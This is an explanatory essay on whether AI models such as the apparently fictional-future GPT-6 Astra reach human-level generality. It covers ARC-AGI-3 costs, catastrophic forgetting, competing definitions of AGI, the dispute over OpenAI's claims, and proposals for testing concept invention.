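The acceleration may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power all at once. Such a burst would not continue at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,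 which could distort comparisons between older and newer models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of model capabilities don't show the same break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this difference to variation in how well models use longer outputs.

Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to few-shot learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 did far better on ARC-AGI-1. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss does not measure this stage at all.

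The omission also matters for open-weight models. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall.

### What a game costs

Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Without the bonuses, a person cost about $12.78 per attempt, so Astra cost about 27 times as much.

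Astra's cost compares better with people's when measured per completed game, because Astra finished nearly every game and many people did not. On the hardest games that ARC Prize accepted, two in ten testers succeeded. Ten attempts and two bonuses cost about $138, or $69 per success, and Astra's price is five times that.

The comparison is much less favorable to Astra if it counts energy. Most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. But Astra's price also covers more than electricity, including hardware and any profit OpenAI makes, so dividing it by the brain's electricity cost would be misleading. Neither figure includes the cost of training Astra or raising a person.

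With the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra cost $23,457 to run on the whole set with no reasoning and $17,332 at the maximum setting. Thinking longer before a move probably reduced the number of moves enough to offset the cost of the extra reasoning.

### What remains after the task

When Astra finishes a game, its weights are the same as when it started. Changing them would make the learning last, but it can also damage what the network learned before. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to learn one task after another without it. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first.

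A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show why. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the answer is 3.

```
                         a     b     Answer to A    Answer to B
Correct                                   2              3
After training on A      1     1          2              1
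Then training on B       3     1          4              3
Best for both            3    -1          2              3
```

The model can fit both tasks, as the last row shows. But the second input in task B is 0, so training on B never changes b, and the model's answer to A becomes wrong. Training on a mix of old and new examples would lead to the solution in the last row. For a large language model, that means keeping suitable old data and using compute to train on it again.

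Notes and summaries avoid the problem because they don't change the model's weights. They work well within a game, where the model mainly has to remember rules, positions and failed plans. They can also help with a later attempt at the same task, as they did for leading models playing Earthborne Rangers. But notes take up context, and the model has to find and interpret them each time. They are also less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly a robot should grip a wet plate.

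It is less clear what carries over to a different task. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model's notes last for one game, whereas a human tester could bring habits from the first game of a session to the ninth. Researchers could test for carryover by having a model play a series of new games, with and without its notes from earlier ones, and comparing how many actions it needs. They could then have it replay the first game to see what it had kept.

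Several methods try to make learning last by changing a model's weights. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, it lists facts that follow from the text and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that improves its later answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 32.7% of questions about it correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. But as the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

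Another approach gives the network a separate memory. Google's Titans design, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, has a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. The weights change more when the memory predicts the text badly, and old contents gradually fade. The researchers report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens, but this mainly helps with one very long text, not with keeping a skill for months.

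In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. Their model has a large table of memory slots, and training changes only the slots that the model uses much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After the model learned new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and is common in test-time training, and by 89% when they retrained the whole network. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on which weights change. But storing facts is easier than learning a procedure, and the experiment did not test whether learning one skill helped with the next.

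Zhao and colleagues' puzzle solver, CHARM, keeps its shared network frozen and uses a new list of numbers for each puzzle. This completely protects it from forgetting, but also means that solving one puzzle can't help it solve the next.

Some companies do update a model's weights after release. In September 2025, the makers of the coding tool Cursor described how they retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on records of which suggestions people accept. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave it plenty of feedback to learn from, but a few corrections from a single programmer would hardly affect it.

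## What would count as human-level generality?

People usually call an AI with human-level generality artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and a few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Researchers have never agreed on a definition, so a model can count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

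ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels, summarised in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures ten separate abilities.

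| Definition | What it measures | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | How efficiently a system learns new skills | "A human"; in the tests, members of the public |
| OpenAI | Performance at paid work | "Humans", presumably those who do the work |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks | People skilled at each task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |

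### Learning any skill

Of the four definitions, only ARC Prize's is mainly about learning. ARC Prize rejects OpenAI's definition as a measure of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge.

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best models of late 2026 learn with fewer actions than a typical successful player. But the definition covers any skill, and no model learned to load a simulated washing machine from five practice episodes. It is also unclear which human an AI has to match. If it is the most efficient learner of each skill, the AI has to match the fastest learners of chess, Finnish and the violin, which no single person can do. Matching a typical person is a much lower standard, and ARC Prize's use of ordinary members of the public suggests that it means a typical person.

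A system could pass a test of this kind without being general, because any test covers only a sample of skills. If its developers had trained it on similar tasks, it might do well on the sample and still be slow to learn anything else.

### Doing most paid work

EconoTimes points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave no score on GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The launch results therefore didn't show whether Astra met the company's own definition. They did include OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

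Paid work also requires reliability. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. At 80%, a job of five such consecutive stages would succeed only a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33), unless someone caught and fixed the mistakes. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence about AI in general, but this system was far from being able to replace a manager.

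A company could meet OpenAI's definition by training a separate system for each of several hundred occupations. Together, the systems might outperform people at most paid work, although none of them could learn a new occupation.

A standard based on economically valuable work can also change without anyone redefining it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI makes translation almost free, for example, translation will make up a smaller share of the economy's value, and the work that remains valuable will be whatever AI still does badly.

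### Matching skilled people

In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a "competent" AGI performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent AGI outperforms everyone. Todd supports the comparison with skilled people because employers rarely hire at random. This standard is demanding because an AI would have to match a typical professional translator at translation and a typical accountant at accounting, while a person needs only one profession.

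The 2025 update of the scheme classified AI as "emerging" AGI, the level below "competent". Models have improved greatly since then, and many would probably beat the median professional at some programming and mathematics tasks. It is harder to establish whether they would do so across a wide range of tasks. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly wrote for Google DeepMind that the field lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence, and announced a contest to create some (*Measuring progress toward AGI*).

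The result also depends on which tasks count. Suppose an AI beats the median skilled person at 60 of the 100 tasks in a test. The AI is competent if "most tasks" is enough, but it is a poor candidate for general intelligence if the other 40 are the ones that require learning something new.

### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues base their ten abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. They adapt the psychologists' tests for AI and weight each ability at 10%, so a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't measure Astra or its successors.

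AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That describes its total score fairly but not the remaining work, because some points are much harder to gain than others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, even though the total more than doubled between them. The best models of late 2026 still don't change their weights when they learn a game. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, but it couldn't learn a job over several months as an employee does.

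The weights also give adaptation a much smaller role than ARC Prize does. Reasoning about new problems is one of the ten abilities, and course slides from Rose-Hulman (2026) list five parts of it: deduction, induction, understanding other people's minds, planning and adaptation. Adaptation here means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. A model could fail at all five and still score 90%.

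The tests in *A Definition of AGI* isolate each ability because, on a broader task, a system can use one strength to make up for a weakness. Astra does something like this when it uses notes and saved reasoning in place of lasting memory. But even full marks on all ten abilities would not show that a system could combine them in a long project. People who do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others, so a short test can predict a lot about a person's abilities. The same may not be true of a machine, especially if its developers have trained it on similar tests.

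### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and said "it might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

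That is not a formal announcement. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* cites a report by The New Stack that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Nobody can check Brockman's claim without a stated definition.

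Marcus replied the same day that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but not proof of AGI, despite the test's name. He challenged Brockman with ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

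ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, given how poorly models do with laundry. But people also fail at things that other people find trivial, so a single failure doesn't show that a system lacks human-level generality. Whether the system can learn the task after a few tries matters more.

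Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, since nobody would dispute the arrival of a real AGI. This argument is weak because people who define AGI differently could still disagree about a system that matched humans in every measurable way.

### Do critics move the goalposts?

Some people accuse critics of raising the standard each time a machine meets it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of this. He is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but he challenged Astra with the ten tasks from his bet, and Forrester considers several of them closer to superintelligence.

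The dates don't support the idea that Marcus raised his standard after Astra. He and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, ten months before the paper with Hendrycks appeared. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks are far beyond ordinary people. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion, gleem reproduces the list and suggests that four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four would test the most capable people. The easier ones include following the plot of a new film and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The harder ones include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Almost no one can write such a screenplay, so an AI's failure to write one isn't evidence against human-level generality, though its failure to follow a film's plot would be.

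Forrester keeps its standard consistent by judging Astra against criteria it published in August 2025. It concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI", although what Astra learns "dies with the run". But this stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which few people would call general.

ARC Prize has a better answer to the charge, because it announced in advance that its tests would change. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and The Decoder described ARC-AGI-3 at its launch as an attempt to measure the next open gap. Still, ARC Prize put "AGI" in the name and has called its series the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence, so it is partly responsible if people expect a full score to mean more than that one gap has closed.

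Researchers can also have good reasons to replace a test that AI has passed. Chollet hoped that a human-level ARC solver could also learn many other human tasks. Models now get nearly full marks on the puzzles but still struggle to learn some simple physical tasks, so the puzzles predict less than he hoped. Researchers who ignored this just to look consistent would be keeping a bad measure.

In his December 2024 analysis of o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule stays the same even though the tests change, so the series has a possible end point and a system could qualify.

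In practice, someone has to decide when to stop looking for such tasks, and how long each test lasts offers some guidance. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before the o3 preview did well on it, whereas Astra nearly reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. If existing models could pass several new tests by different designers on the day each test was released, it would be reasonable to conclude that the gap had closed. That conclusion would apply only to tasks that are easy for ordinary people, and the next gap on ARC Prize's list may not involve such tasks.

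### Inventing new concepts

ARC Prize's next target is what it calls the invention gap. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

Cao and Yang (2026) set out the most detailed version of the argument in July, in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They distinguish searching for a solution in a given vocabulary from extending the vocabulary with new concepts, such as negative numbers, entropy and the gene, each of which let people express and solve problems they couldn't before. They call AI's difficulty with extending the vocabulary the vocabulary gap.

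They use description length to define a useful new concept. It has to shorten the solutions to a whole family of tasks by more than its own definition costs, and it has to bring some tasks within reach of a limited search. Suppose a language has 15 operations and room for one more, so that naming an operation takes 4 bits, and the search can try a million programs. Three of the operations often occur together, and the solver turns them into a single new one, whose definition takes 3 × 4 = 12 bits:

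```
                          Before                 After
One 4-step task           16 bits                12 + 8 = 20 bits
Ten such tasks            160 bits               12 + 80 = 92 bits
Task using the three      7 steps,               3 steps,
  operations twice        171 million programs   4,096 programs
```

The new operation isn't worth defining for one task, but it saves a lot over ten. It also brings the last task, which was far beyond the search limit, well within it.

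Cao and Yang's formula doesn't quite capture this idea, because it treats any task beyond the search limit as having an infinitely long solution. If the family includes such a task, the total length before the change is infinite, so any finite total afterwards counts as an improvement, however clumsy the new concept is. Comparing lengths only for tasks that were already solvable would fix the problem.

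Cao and Yang imagine testing a model that has never trained on mathematics and has no concept of number. They would show it five apples, seven chairs and three people, and check whether it forms the concept of number by itself, keeps it and uses it elsewhere. They say that no current system does this. The experiment would be very hard to run on a language model, because almost any large collection of text is full of numbers.

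They accept that DreamCoder does something similar within one small language. But its new operations only abbreviate combinations of old ones, which raises the question of whether inventing a concept differs from combining existing ones. Mathematicians can define numbers using only sets, and this doesn't make number a less valuable concept. The difference is probably one of degree. A concept such as number is useful for far more tasks than anyone who first formed it had in mind.

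This makes a new concept hard to evaluate, which Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. In harder cases, the standard doesn't exist yet. Nobody could have measured the full value of the concept of entropy with the tests that existed before it, because much of that value came from later theories and machines that depended on it. Human scientists cope with this partly by having many people pursue ideas with no obvious use and keeping the ones that later prove valuable.

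Cao and Yang then rank systems by how much they decide for themselves:

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers directly, using given concepts | Ordinary assistants |
| L1 | Improves its answers using a fixed check | Coding agents with tests |
| L2 | Adds some concepts of its own, within goals that people set | DreamCoder, AI systems that propose research ideas |
| L3 | Invents lasting concepts and revises its own standards | None |

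The refinement loops that solve grid puzzles are at L1. A system that searches for a mathematical proof and has a program check it is also at L1, even if it proves the Riemann hypothesis, so the levels rank independence rather than difficulty. Most of the famous AI proofs came after July, and they would be evidence of invention if mathematicians started using new concepts from them to solve unrelated problems. Astra's shorthand for ARC-AGI-3 is less promising as evidence of invention, since Huxiu notes that Astra doesn't keep it from one task to the next.

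### Would ordinary people pass?

Most people would fail a test that required them to invent a concept as important as number or entropy. They learned about numbers from other people. The Pirahã, who live in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, and in experiments that Michael Frank and colleagues published in 2008, Pirahã adults had trouble remembering exact quantities. The Pirahã are as intelligent as anyone else, so human-level intelligence can't require inventing the concept of number alone.

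ARC Prize writes that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". This may be true of humanity as a whole, but most individuals never make a scientific discovery. A fairer comparison would be between one model and one person, or between thousands of copies of a model and a research community.

People do invent things on a smaller scale all the time, such as words, house rules and makeshift tools. Deaf children in Nicaragua even developed a new sign language after schools brought them into contact in the late 1970s. ARC Prize follows the design principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and kept only tasks that some members of the public could solve. If it applies the same rule to ARC-AGI-4, the benchmark will have to test small inventions like these.

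Scoring these tests will be difficult. If the designers decide in advance which concept is correct, the test measures whether a player can rediscover it, and a model may already know it from training. The designers could instead let players define their own shorthand in an unfamiliar setting and measure how much it helps them with later, unseen tasks. The designers wouldn't need to know the best concept beforehand, and ordinary people could take the same test.

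### Evidence that would be hard to deny

Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the word "general" covers too much. The same applies to human-level adaptation. A sceptic could explain away any one of the results below, but it would be hard to dismiss all of them if a single system achieved them:

- **New kinds of task:** After the model's release, outsiders design tasks in several formats that its developers have not seen. The model learns them from as few examples or attempts as a typical member of the public, including in the comparison the people who give up.
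- **Known practice:** The developers disclose how much similar material was in the training data, and a version trained without it does almost as well.
- **No special preparation:** The model uses the same general-purpose software for puzzles, board games, office work and robots, without instructions tailored to any of them.
- **Changed conditions:** It still does well when the symbols have new meanings, actions sometimes fail at random, or the goal changes halfway through.
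- **Reliability:** Once it has learned a task, it succeeds about as consistently as a person who has learned it, not just in its best run.
- **Lasting skills:** It can still do the task months later, learns related tasks faster because of it, and has not become worse at anything else.
- **Useful inventions:** Without being told to, it forms concepts or tools that help with tasks it had not yet seen, at least as often as ordinary people do in the same test.
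- **A failed search for gaps:** Several independent groups spend a year looking for tasks that most people can learn in an hour and the model can't, and find none.
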